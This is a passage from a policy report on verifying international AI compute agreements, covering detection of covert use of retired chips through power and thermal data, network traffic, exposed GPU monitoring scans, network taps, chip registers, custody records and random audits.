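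Photographs are also useful against a site that makes its own electricity, because its generators can be visible even if the site doesn't appear in utility records. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power could make it normal for sites to be missing from those records. At Colossus, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but a chartered aircraft photographed 35 in spring 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. Overhead images clearly succeeded in revealing the number of turbines, but the location of Colossus was already publicly known.

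### What heat adds

Thermal cameras measure infrared radiation from warm surfaces, so they can in principle distinguish a working site from an idle one. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising because the heat from computing is hard to hide, though they accept that an operator could release it somewhere less visible.

The free images are too coarse for most searches. *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating heat in cities, gives the resolution of the Landsat satellite's thermal images as 100 metres per pixel, with one image every 16 days. Each pixel covers 10,000 square metres, five times the area of the 10 MW building described above. Spread evenly over one pixel, 1 MW of heat comes to 100 watts per square metre, about a tenth of strong midday sunlight. Much of that heat also leaves as warm air, which the camera largely does not detect because it is designed to image the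 ground through the atmosphere. A 1 MW site would probably be hard to pick out among sunlit roofs and car parks, at least by day.

SatVu, a British company, sells much sharper images. Its HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. At that resolution, a 2,000-square-metre building would fill about 160 pixels, but a shipping container would fill only two or three. The Federation of American Scientists expects such images to show useful details of buildings, but leaves the study of thermal images of data centres to future research.

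The published examples are encouraging, but they involve very large, known facilities. SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, showing heat from its cooling systems and substations. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* (Space.com) reports that the mine uses 700 MW, 70 times as much as a 10 MW site. *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* (Developments Today) describes HotSat-2 images from May 2026 that, according to SatVu, show reduced operations at India's Jamnagar refinery. SatVu has a commercial interest in these claims, and none of the examples shows how small a site its cameras could find in a search.

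### Ordinary sites that look the same

Thousands of lawful buildings have the power and cooling that an unregistered site would need, so finding a building with both is only a first step. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, with 70% confidence. That range is probably too low because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese facilities. For data centres above 0.1 MW, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Nobody counted the sites above 1 MW separately, so their number is between roughly 1,325 and 30,000.

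Most of these data centres do little AI work. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to uses other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but an investigator who finds an unknown data centre still has to find out what kind of chips it contains.

Other steady loads can also look like AI sites. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 US cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, which is well above the size of a 10,000-chip site. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. At 1 MW, an AI site can look like a large hospital, cold store or telephone exchange. At 100 kW, the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of similar size.

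Combining methods rules out some sites that could be mistaken for data centres. A smelter's electricity use can resemble a data centre's, but the site looks nothing like one. A large office may have similar cooling equipment, but it uses much less power at night. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to exclude because they also run chips day and night in buildings designed to remove heat.

### When an old data centre restarts

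Retired chips may well be reused in a building that was already a data centre. It has a grid connection, chillers and perhaps racks, so the operator does not need to clear land, pour foundations or install cooling towers, which are the changes that satellite photographs detect best. The Federation of American Scientists notes that after construction, the visible signs of activity may be no more than a few parked vehicles, which suggest only that staff are there.

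Restarting a closed data centre changes its electricity use and heat output. The verifier can compare the building with its own past, whereas it can compare a new site only with other buildings of a similar size. Suppose the data centre uses 50 kW for lights and security while closed, then starts running 1,030 A100s. Its load would rise to about 1,050 kW, 21 times its previous level. Other buildings, such as hospitals, may use 1 MW all year, but their load is unlikely to rise to that level overnight.

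The same chips would be much less noticeable in a data centre that already drew 10 MW, since they would add only about 10%. A new tenant with ordinary servers could cause the same increase. If the operator removed ordinary servers to make room, total consumption might hardly change. Scher and Thiergart estimate that about 500 existing data centres have more than 10 MW of capacity, enough for 5,000 H100s, so there are many places to hide chips this way.

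Thermal images could help where utility records are unavailable. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promotes them to investors as a way to tell when a new data centre goes live, from the heat of its rooftop chillers, substations and cooling plant. The same approach should work for a restart if the verifier has earlier images of the building while it was off, preferably taken in similar weather. A satellite that passes every 16 days would take only five or six images during a 90-day training run, and clouds could spoil some of them.

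A sensible search would therefore start with a list of closed and underused data centres and ask utilities for several years of meter readings from each. This list would be much shorter than one of all buildings with a steady load. The search would still produce false alarms, particularly when demand for computing rises. For example, if the owners of China's underused centres found customers at about the same time, dozens of lawful restarts could look like a secret one.

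### Illegal mining as a precedent

Finding illegal cryptocurrency mines is probably the closest real test of such a search. Miners run specialised chips around the clock, often in buildings meant for something else. Some steal electricity, so they have a reason to hide, and the utility has a financial reason to find them.

In May 2021, West Midlands Police in England raided an industrial unit in Sandwell that they believed was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 computers mining bitcoin on stolen electricity. If each machine drew 1 to 3 kW, the mine used 100 to 300 kW, close to the smallest size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider. The case suggests that heat can expose even a small site when somebody has a reason to look at the building. The police's mistake also shows that heat reveals little about the activity inside.

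The miners had bypassed the meter, so the stolen electricity would not have appeared in the customer's readings. A utility can still detect a bypass by comparing the electricity entering a neighbourhood with the total recorded by its customers' meters. A persistent gap suggests theft, although faulty meters and ordinary cable losses also contribute. The gap does not show which building is taking the electricity.

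This method would not catch a covert AI operator who paid for the electricity, because the utility would record normal consumption and have no losses to investigate. Successful raids also do not provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many mines the police and utilities have missed.

### Why a good test still produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a verifier screens 30,000 sites, five of which are covert AI sites. Its test flags 95% of covert sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

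True alarms: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

False alarms: 29,995 × 0.01 ≈ 300

The verifier would get about 305 alarms, of which about one in 64 would be real. The test is accurate for any single site, but most alarms would be false because there are 6,000 times as many innocent sites as covert ones. The test would also have a 23% chance of missing at least one of the five covert sites.

Real searches would probably do worse. The 30,000 figure is the upper estimate for data centres above 0.1 MW and excludes other buildings with steady loads. If the verifier also had to screen a million commercial customers, the same 1% false-alarm rate would add 10,000 false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive outside sign for sites of 100 kW, so 95% detection with 1% false alarms looks very optimistic.

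A second test can help greatly if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would reduce the 300 false alarms to three and keep about 4.5 of the correct ones. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, which is reasonable for a site that looks ordinary from outside but uses an unusual amount of electricity. But a lawful cryptocurrency mine has both a steady load and hot cooling equipment, so both tests would tend to flag it. If half of the 300 false alarms came from such sites, about 150 would remain after the second test.

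Each additional test can also discard a real site. If a site stayed on the list only when both tests flagged it, the chance of losing at least one of the five real sites would rise from 23% to about 40%. The verifier would do better to use the second test to decide which sites to inspect first, rather than to clear the others permanently.

### From a list of suspects to an inspection

Paper records are the cheapest way to shorten the list of candidate sites. Permits, company filings and electricity contracts can identify a cold store or a declared cryptocurrency mine, although an operator could easily use a false business name. Records that trace chips to their owners can raise the priority of some sites, as can reports from employees, contractors and neighbours, whom Wasil and colleagues include among potential whistleblowers. A small site leaves fewer of these clues because it has fewer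 staff and suppliers.

Ground sensors can help check a particular address. Cooling compressors and fans make the ground vibrate, which may reveal equipment in an underground site that satellites can't detect. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this as a tool for confirming suspicions, because somebody has to place the sensors nearby and an operator could dampen the vibrations.

An inspector inside the building can check much more directly, by opening the racks and identifying the chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for challenge inspections, in which one party can demand a visit to a suspected site in another's territory. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images in a similar way, to check what states have told it and to plan its visits, as Wasil and colleagues note.

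Inspections are slow, however. Five teams each visiting two sites a week would need about 30 weeks to inspect the 305 sites in the example, while a 90-day training run would finish in 13 weeks. The order of visits and the alarm threshold therefore matter. Scher and Thiergart also expect resistance to inspecting hundreds or thousands of data centres, some of which run classified government networks.

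A country might refuse a visit to hide AI chips or to protect an unrelated military secret. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make refusal a violation, or treat it as evidence of one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That would deter stalling, but with 300 false alarms it would also force many honest operators to choose between opening a sensitive site and accepting a finding against them. Inspectors could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance to check only for AI chips. This is harder where AI chips and other equipment share a room, and Scher and colleagues ask parties to avoid mixing them.

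### What intelligence agencies might find

Public research may considerably understate what governments can detect. Epoch AI's search for data centres starts from news, rumours and existing databases. In 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that these sources will miss some obscure sites, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity. An intelligence agency can look for sites that have left no public trace by recruiting an employee, intercepting messages or breaking into a utility's records, and it may have better satellite images than those on sale.

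Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, each of which could in principle be enough by itself if fully developed. They treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find sites smaller than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Neither paper can estimate how much smaller, because the agencies' methods and success rates are secret. Baker and colleagues write that it is unclear how effective intelligence is and that third parties would find its evidence hard to verify. A government that learned of a site from an informant might be unable to prove its accusation without exposing that person. It could instead use the tip to request an inspection, which would let other countries see the chips for themselves.

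Intelligence is probably most useful against a large state programme, which needs many staff, suppliers and officials, any of whom might talk. A few people running 100 old servers in a rented building would give an intelligence agency far fewer potential sources, and the agency would need some reason to look for them.

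## What network traffic and exposed monitoring data reveal

A reactivated server needs data as well as electricity. It may exchange data with other chips, another building or people using the model. A verifier who can observe that traffic has a clue to the reuse that does not depend on power or heat.

### Which traffic an outsider can see

| Traffic | What it carries | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
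| Between chips | Intermediate results and parameter updates for a shared job | Someone with equipment inside the building |
| Between buildings | The same data, if a job spans several sites, and copies of models | Whoever runs the connecting cable or has a tap on it |
| To users or the internet | Prompts, answers, downloads and sometimes monitoring data | The internet provider, and to some extent anybody online |

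Operators usually encrypt traffic that leaves a building, but an observer on the link can still record how much data passes, when, and between which addresses. A chatbot tends to receive short requests and send back longer answers gradually, as it generates them. A chatbot with many users connects to many addresses and is probably busier by day than at night. Traffic between the servers in a large training job comes in regular bursts, one for each training step.

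A training run can involve very heavy traffic inside a building and almost none outside it. To estimate how much data must enter and leave, suppose 1,030 A100s train a 70-billion-parameter model using 10²⁴ FLOP in total. At about six operations per parameter for each token, they would process about 2.4 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that text takes up less than 10 TB, which fits on one large hard drive. The finished model takes up 140 GB. An operator could carry the text in and the model out on drives, and the run itself would need no outside connection.

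Splitting the same job between two buildings changes this. If the chips process four million tokens per step, a step takes about 13 seconds, and each building then has to send the other 140 GB of corrections. That is about 86 gigabits per second in each direction, continuously for 90 days, which would stand out on most private lines. Exchanging results once every hundred steps would cut the average to less than one gigabit per second, though it would probably make the training somewhat worse. Light traffic between two sites is therefore weak evidence that they are working separately.

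Serving users requires a steady but not necessarily fast connection. If 100 A100s ran 50 copies of the same model, and each copy held 20 conversations at 28 tokens per second, the text would amount to only 0.9 megabits per second. Encryption and addressing could multiply that many times over, but an ordinary office line could still carry it. The number of network addresses is a better clue than the volume of traffic, but an operator can make a thousand users look like a single connection by sending everything through one relay.

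### What Lava found

Some operators expose far more than their traffic patterns, apparently by accident. DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program, reads the temperature, utilisation, memory use, power draw and errors of a server's chips and publishes the readings over the network for the operator's monitoring system to collect. The data also includes each chip's exact model and a unique identifier. If the server accepts connections from the internet, strangers can read this data too.

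Lava, an Israeli security company, scanned for such servers four times between March and May 2026. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that Lava found more than 2,000, belonging to nearly 300 organisations. None required a login. Together they listed over 12,000 individual chips, worth an estimated $100 million, ranging from gaming cards to the B300, part of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation.

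Lava also found 12,096 servers where a second program, Node Exporter, was exposing readings from the high-speed adapters that link machines in a cluster. These included whether each link was active and how busy the network was. One server's readings showed it was a Dell model with an active port running at 400 gigabits per second. Where both programs were exposed, Lava could connect a chip's activity to the server and network around it. This is unusually rich evidence, because outsiders normally can't see traffic between chips.

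On 22 October 2026, Lava published an analysis of the servers with Chinese addresses. According to The Vanguard USA, it counted 4,724 Nvidia GPUs there, including 32 B300s, enough to fill four eight-chip servers. The count also included:

- 374 chips of the Blackwell generation, across four models. About 86% were in groups of eight, which is typical of servers built for computing.
- 1,156 RTX 4090 gaming cards, which have been under US export restrictions since 2023.
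- 160 of the Chinese-market RTX 4090D cards.

The total of 4,724 chips in China is hard to reconcile with Lava's earlier figures, which Help Net Security gives as 5,274 in the United States, 2,054 in Romania and 1,967 in China. The later analysis may have used more scans or a different way of assigning addresses to countries, but neither report explains the difference. The number of chips on Chinese addresses is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

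Lava found nearly 60% of the chips in the worldwide sample at zero utilisation, but cautions that this was a snapshot and does not represent the AI industry as a whole. Repeated scans would reveal more about retired hardware than a single one. A chip that showed no activity for months and then ran at full load might have been reactivated, and a chip whose identifier moved from one address to another might have changed hands. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of repeated scans.

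### Nvidia's response

Nvidia did not deny the findings. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson says that diverted controlled products amount to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". The spokesperson calls this "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing capacity China already has, and concludes that smuggling is "a nonfactor".

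The scan can neither confirm nor refute that, because it found 32 B300s on exposed servers but could not detect any behind a firewall. Nvidia's percentage has a similar weakness, because court cases cover only the schemes that investigators discovered. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in how common smuggling appears, since evidence that it is widespread would strengthen the case for tighter controls on the company's sales.

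### Why an address proves neither location nor a breach

Researchers identify a server's country by looking up its internet address in a database that matches blocks of addresses to places. Lava itself warned that this "is not definitive". A proxy, virtual private network or tunnel can route traffic through a machine in China while the chips are elsewhere, or make a smuggled chip in China appear to be in Singapore.

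The address does not identify the chip's owner either. Tom's Hardware places the B300s in the network of the state-owned carrier China Telecom and writes that "they are there", but says Lava cannot establish exactly where. The Vanguard USA traces the carrier's name to a report by The Information and notes that Lava's post does not mention it. Even if the servers are on China Telecom's network, they could belong to a customer, since the carrier sells internet access.

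Lava also said its finding "does not establish that any export-control violation occurred". Shipping a B300 to China requires a US licence, so its presence there would be highly suspicious, but an investigator would still need to know who exported it, when, and on what authority, which the readings don't show. Nor do they prove that they came from a real chip, since anyone can set up a server that publishes invented readings. Physical identification is stronger evidence. Bloomberg traced a GB300 rack in Shanghai by a serial number in loan papers, as described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

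### Why scanning finds careless operators

A scan finds a chip only if its operator runs the monitoring program, connects the server to the internet and leaves the readings open instead of blocking access with a firewall. The 12,000 chips in Lava's sample equal about 0.06% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted, and actual coverage is lower because the sample includes gaming cards.

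Many of the exposed operators seem to have been hurried or inexperienced. Lava's co-founder Yakir Kadkoda says in Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* that cloud companies are adding chips faster than they can secure them, and that customers often don't know what they are exposing. The largest group of exposed servers was at the cloud provider Voltage Park, which said its customers had installed all 71 DCGM Exporter programs that Lava found there. Operators are just as careless with the management controllers in their servers. Mitchell's *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (2026) reports that Lava found more than 36,000 of these open to the internet.

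The method will probably find less in future, because Lava advises operators to keep these programs off the public internet and its publicity gives anyone with smuggled chips a reason to do so. Lava also found a flaw that let outsiders crash the monitoring program, and Nvidia fixed it in version 4.8.2. An owner who relies on such readings to watch idle racks should install the fix and check the machines if there is an unexplained gap in the data.

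Scanning is still worth doing because it is cheap, needs no cooperation, and is one of the few methods that can produce leads on unaccounted-for chips. A hit gives investigators an address and a list of identifiers to pursue, but an empty result is almost no evidence that a country or company has no hidden chips.

### How a network tap works

At a known site, the verifier can record traffic at its source. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system for rival states that do not trust each other's electronics. The system can be added to existing AI hardware, which matters for old chips with no trustworthy monitoring built in. Its central device is a network tap, which copies the data passing along a cable without interrupting it.

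1. The verifier places taps on the links between a group of AI servers and everything outside the group.
2. Each tap turns the copied data into a series of hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and changing even one character of the data would produce a different code.
3. The tap signs the hashes and sends only those to the verifier. The operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed computing environment on the site.
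5. That environment checks the data against the hashes, examines the work and gives the verifier a result in a format both sides have agreed on.

The hashes commit the operator to a record before it knows which parts the verifier will ask about. If the operator later altered the data, the hashes would no longer match. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a disguise has to withstand methods developed after it was used.

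### Rerunning recorded work

A matching hash proves that the data is what passed through the cable, but not that it came from the work the operator declared. To check that, the sealed environment repeats the work. Suppose the record contains a question and an answer, and the operator says that a particular approved model produced the answer. The environment gives that model the same question and compares its answer with the recorded one. If an undeclared model wrote the original, the two answers should differ. Cankaya aims for such reruns to account for nearly all the data leaving the servers.

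The verifier does not have to rerun everything. If a share f of the records contains hidden work, and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the records contain hidden work, 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching it. If only 0.1% do, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. These figures assume that a rerun always exposes hidden work, which no real test has shown.

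Cankaya argues that imperfect detection can be enough to deter cheating, drawing on work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A state that wants to cheat secretly has to escape every check, and it will be deterred if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. This argument seems right for a state that depends on the agreement surviving. It applies less well to a state that needs only 90 days of secret training and would not mind being found out afterwards.

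Mismatches can also have innocent causes. A stray particle may flip a bit in memory, or the checking software may misjudge an unusual case. The system won't deter cheating if the operator can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical errors and agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

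### Why nearly all links need a tap

Randomly checking recorded traffic will not find hidden work that uses an untapped link, no matter how many records are checked. Tapping 95% of a site's links gives less than 95% of the protection, because the operator can send the hidden work over a link that isn't tapped. As the chatbot example showed, one slow connection could serve a thousand users.

The verifier must therefore confirm that there are no other routes out. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring the taps' cabling, the outer perimeter, and everyone who enters or leaves and the devices they handle. Sensors would also check for suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Although the method is supposed to rely on data, these measures require a lot of physical security, and a busy site with many tenants and cables would be much harder to cover than a single isolated hall.

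Even monitoring all the outside links can miss training on local data, because that training may send nothing through them. Cankaya proposes adding other checks, such as accounting for the computing capacity the declared work should have used and challenging the operator to show what is in the chips' memory. Power meters would also help.

Tapping the links between chips would expose such training more directly, but it would produce enormous records. A single port running at 400 gigabits per second carries about 4.3 million gigabytes a day, compared with about 10 gigabytes for the text from the thousand conversations. The operator would have to store all the link traffic or be able to reproduce it exactly on demand, which is a strong reason to put the taps at the boundary.

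### Secrets, cost and readiness

The traffic contains customers' data and business secrets, so the operator would never let a rival copy it freely. Under Cankaya's design, no confidential data leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The operator receives a copy of everything the taps send out and can check that it contains only the expected hashes. Each side relies on processors it made itself, and the two sides share only simple optical parts that both can inspect. Experience in nuclear arms control supports this caution, since researchers there have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

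Cankaya expects operators and governments to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets, not measured costs. They come to about $8,200 and $820 for an A100 server at the peak price of about $82,000 that Tom's Hardware gives. The monitoring budget for old hardware is therefore small, particularly if its owner wrote it off at a lower price.

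As of late 2026, the components are much further along than the complete system. Optical splitters and one-way data links are established products, and Cankaya believes the system can in principle use off-the-shelf components. Amodo Design, which supplied the H200 in both current-probe studies, has published a first test of memory wiping, one of the supporting defences. The complete system is still a working draft, and Cankaya wants experts to look for flaws in the written design before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. Nobody knows how it would perform against a determined state.

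### The simpler test for a retired site

A verifier needs few of these measures at a site declared retired. The site has no customers to serve, so the verifier can require the operator to disconnect the servers' network cables, and can then inspect the empty ports. The site also has no traffic to store or rerun, and few secrets to protect.

Disconnecting the cables between servers is as important as disconnecting the site from the internet. Without those cables, the 1,030 A100s become 129 separate servers. At 40% utilisation, one eight-chip server would need 116 days to perform 10²² FLOP and almost 32 years to perform 10²⁴. Each server could still run a finished model for somebody in the room, or answer a batch of questions and save the answers to a drive, so the verifier would also need to check power use.

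If some links have to stay connected, an agreement can require them to stay silent. "Silent" needs a careful definition, because network equipment exchanges routine messages even when nobody is using it. A management controller may also be active on a server that looks switched off. Nvidia notes that the controller can do some tasks without powering the server on. The agreement would have to list which devices may send data, how much they may send and to where, and treat any other traffic as a reason to inspect.

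A tap on such a link can be simple, since it only has to count the data and record the addresses. If the permitted equipment sends 10 megabytes a day, the text from 10 continuous conversations at 28 tokens per second each would add about 97 megabytes a day, an obvious change. At a busy data centre, the same increase would go unnoticed in the ordinary traffic.

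## Registers, custody records and random checks

A verifier needs to know where to put meters, probes and network taps before using them to check whether a chip is working. A chip register could provide this information by listing the owner, location and condition of every chip that a rule covers. The verifier can also use the register to notice when a chip goes missing.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find a register of chip locations in seven. The eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), has a global register of compute supply instead. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first step would be to give every state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier and track it throughout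 its life.

### What the register would record

To follow a chip into retirement and back out again, a register would need at least the entries below.

| Event | What the register records | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The processor's identifier, model and date | Chipmaker |
| Assembly | Serial numbers of the board and server that hold it | Server builder |
| Sale | New owner and delivery address | Seller and buyer, separately |
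| Installation | Building and rack | Operator |
| Retirement | New condition: idle, off, stored or broken | Operator |
| Repair | Parts exchanged, with old and new serial numbers | Owner and workshop, separately |
| Destruction | Date, method and witness | Disposal firm and inspector |

When the seller and buyer report a sale separately, the verifier can spot honest mistakes and simple theft. If the seller reports shipping 50 boards and the buyer reports receiving 48, someone has to explain the other two. But a seller and buyer who collude will file matching reports, so the verifier still has to inspect some of the hardware.

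Retirement is the entry most often missing from existing paperwork, because export documents mostly stop at delivery. A register built only from sales would still list a chip as in use at a data centre years after the operator had switched it off or sold it.

The choice of identifier also matters, because a repair workshop can move a processor to another board and anyone can print a label. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using printed serial numbers to screen a large number of chips and a cryptographic identity check to confirm the doubtful ones. The cryptographic check works only on a chip with power, so it is easy for a chip idling in a rack, but inspectors at a warehouse would first have to unpack the chip and install it in a server.

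### A census and a chain of custody

A register that begins today has to cover chips that already exist, so it needs a census. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to enter an agreement through declarations that each party makes when it joins. The verifier can compare the declared total with the makers' sales records. If the makers sold 10,000 A100s to buyers in a country and its census lists 8,200, the country must account for the other 1,800. For old models, many true explanations will be impossible to prove, because owners have been reselling and scrapping A100s since 2020 without reporting it.

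After the census, a chain of custody keeps the record current. In Belfield's version, the last holder in the chain is responsible for a diverted chip. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to report each sale promptly, because they remain responsible until the buyer's name is on the record. They also have a reason to find out who the buyer is.

Current US law is more lenient. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their products unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the products. They may not deliberately avoid finding out, and they must ask questions if they see warning signs. Foreign resellers are also liable under US export law, but US officials may be unable to trace a chip through a foreign company's books without help from that company's government.

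Avellar and Grunewald expect checks on export documents mainly to catch American firms and their subsidiaries selling directly to forbidden customers. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because a seller can forge documents or hide behind a complicated corporate structure.

### Where retirement breaks the record

Resale is the most common cause of gaps in custody records. New chips pass through a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, and then a more scattered network of small resellers. Second-hand sales add more handovers. If each handover had a 95% chance of being recorded correctly, a chip that changed hands five times would have only a 77% chance of a fully correct record.

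A register can become wrong without any sale if a workshop moves the processor from a registered board to an unregistered one. The registered board then goes back to the owner, perhaps with a dead processor on it, and anyone who checks only the label won't notice the swap. A register that links each board to its processor's own identifier would expose the swap, but only if an inspector reads that identifier. The independent Chinese workshops that repair restricted chips have little reason to report their work to a foreign register.

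Bankruptcy puts the hardware into the hands of someone who never agreed to the original conditions of sale, such as an administrator or a lender. Belfield's rule is also weaker here, because the last holder may no longer exist to be held responsible. An agreement could deal with this by making the administrator a holder from the day they are appointed and requiring a count of the hardware before any auction.

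Bulk write-offs are harder to reconstruct afterwards. A company can remove a thousand chips from its accounts in one line and hand them to a disposal firm by the pallet. If 20 of them are diverted, no document shows which 20. To make the missing chips identifiable, the owner has to list every serial number before the pallet leaves and the disposal firm has to confirm each one on arrival, which is simple but tedious.

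Chips sold before registration began have no complete history. American licence applications and export filings record quantities and buyers, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds now. Investigators could probably reconstruct the first sale of an A100 exported in 2021, but they would need its owners' records to trace what happened to it afterwards.

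### The rack in Shanghai

A case from November 2026 shows what a partial record can establish. It involved a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips that weighs over 1,500 kg. The rack was nearly new, but the break in custody is the same as when an old server is resold.

A Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered the rack as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan, and its filings with Chinese regulators included a serial number. Bloomberg's reporters entered that number into a public warranty database, according to the report carried by The Straits Times. The database listed Taiwan's Gigabyte Technology as the manufacturer and gave a model name that matched a GB300 rack. Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack, citing company policy.

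On 30 November Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer, which had received the rack as a sample unit in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it had the necessary export permits and a signed undertaking from the buyer not to resell to restricted destinations. Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* adds that the buyer was not among the seven Southeast Asian firms Washington had just blacklisted, so screening against that list would not have stopped the sale.

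Gigabyte has not named the buyer, and nobody has publicly established who took the rack from Malaysia to Shanghai, when, or whether the buyer knew. The loan papers and the warranty database contain no information about what the chips have computed.

The trace succeeded because a borrower needed to describe its collateral precisely. Another firm at the same site listed 32 servers with H200 chips in its filings but gave no serial numbers, and Bloomberg found those servers harder to trace. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* describes an earlier case in which Bloomberg found that 22 Dell servers sold to Aperia Cloud Services, then an official Nvidia partner in Singapore, had ended up with a company in Shanghai. A person familiar with Dell's sale confirmed the serial numbers. It is again unclear how the servers reached Shanghai, and Aperia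 denies wrongdoing.

A warranty database is a limited register because it identifies a product and its maker but not its current owner or location. With a full register, an official could have looked up the Malaysian buyer on the first day but would still have needed to investigate how the rack left.

### Looking at the hardware

Facility audits check whether the chips on record are actually on site. Inspectors receive the inventory and floor plan in advance, choose a random sample of serial numbers and look for those chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but costly and invasive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. A visit can be useful even if the record is incomplete. If a buyer has supposedly received thousands of chips but the building could hold only a few hundred, the inspector can see the discrepancy without checking any serial numbers.

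A video tour costs less. Staff carry a camera through the building while a remote auditor tells them where to go, which server to open and what code to hold up. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as moderately effective because an operator could replace the live video with synthetic footage, though the auditor's unpredictable instructions make that harder.

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the firm at the centre of the current controversy has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips. The audit may help investigators, but a verifier could not rely on it unless the verifier, rather than the firm, chose the sample of chips to check.

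Random return requests, which Avellar and Grunewald set out in September 2026, reverse the journey:

1. BIS, the US export-control agency, draws serial numbers at random from a central register.
2. The owner has a short time, perhaps 24 to 48 hours, to send each chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, using an established carrier.
3. Trained staff check the chip against the record and look for swapped labels or replicas.
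4. The chip goes back to its owner. A late, missing or altered chip leads to an investigation or an inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective, although nobody yet uses it for export controls. They argue that the burden would be small because data centres already remove chips. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. BIS could also lend the owner a chip while the original was away.

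The method suits retired hardware especially well because removing a chip from an idle server or a storage crate interrupts no work, so an owner who can't produce it has few good excuses. However, Shanghai is only a few hours by air from Kuala Lumpur, so a 48-hour deadline might leave enough time to bring a single chip back. Requiring a known carrier helps, because the carrier's records show where it collected the parcel. Requiring the owner to hand over the parcel within a few hours would be stricter still. Even a punctual return proves only that the owner could produce that chip, not how it had been used.

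### How many chips to check

The formula for random checks of network records also works for chips. If a share p of the registered chips is missing, the chance that n checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing item, the verifier needs n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) random checks, where p is the share of items missing. When p is small, n is close to 3 ÷ p. As with the network records, the verifier needs about 300 checks if 1% are missing and about 3,000 if 0.1% are.

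Belfield argues that inspectors need not audit every chip or seller, because a data centre capable of frontier training needs so many chips that random audits would probably catch a diversion. The formula supports this for large thefts from a register of moderate size, but audits are less likely to catch the loss of a fixed number of old chips from a huge register. The table covers hypothetical cases in which 1,030 A100s, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, are missing from registers of different sizes.

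| Chips in the register | Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.3% | 28 |
| 100,000 | 1.03% | 290 |
| 1 million | 0.103% | 2,900 |
| 20.2 million | 0.0051% | 59,000 |

If the register records retirement as a separate condition, a verifier worried about retired hardware could draw its sample from the 100,000 chips listed as idle, off or stored, instead of using most of its checks on busy chips that other instruments already monitor.

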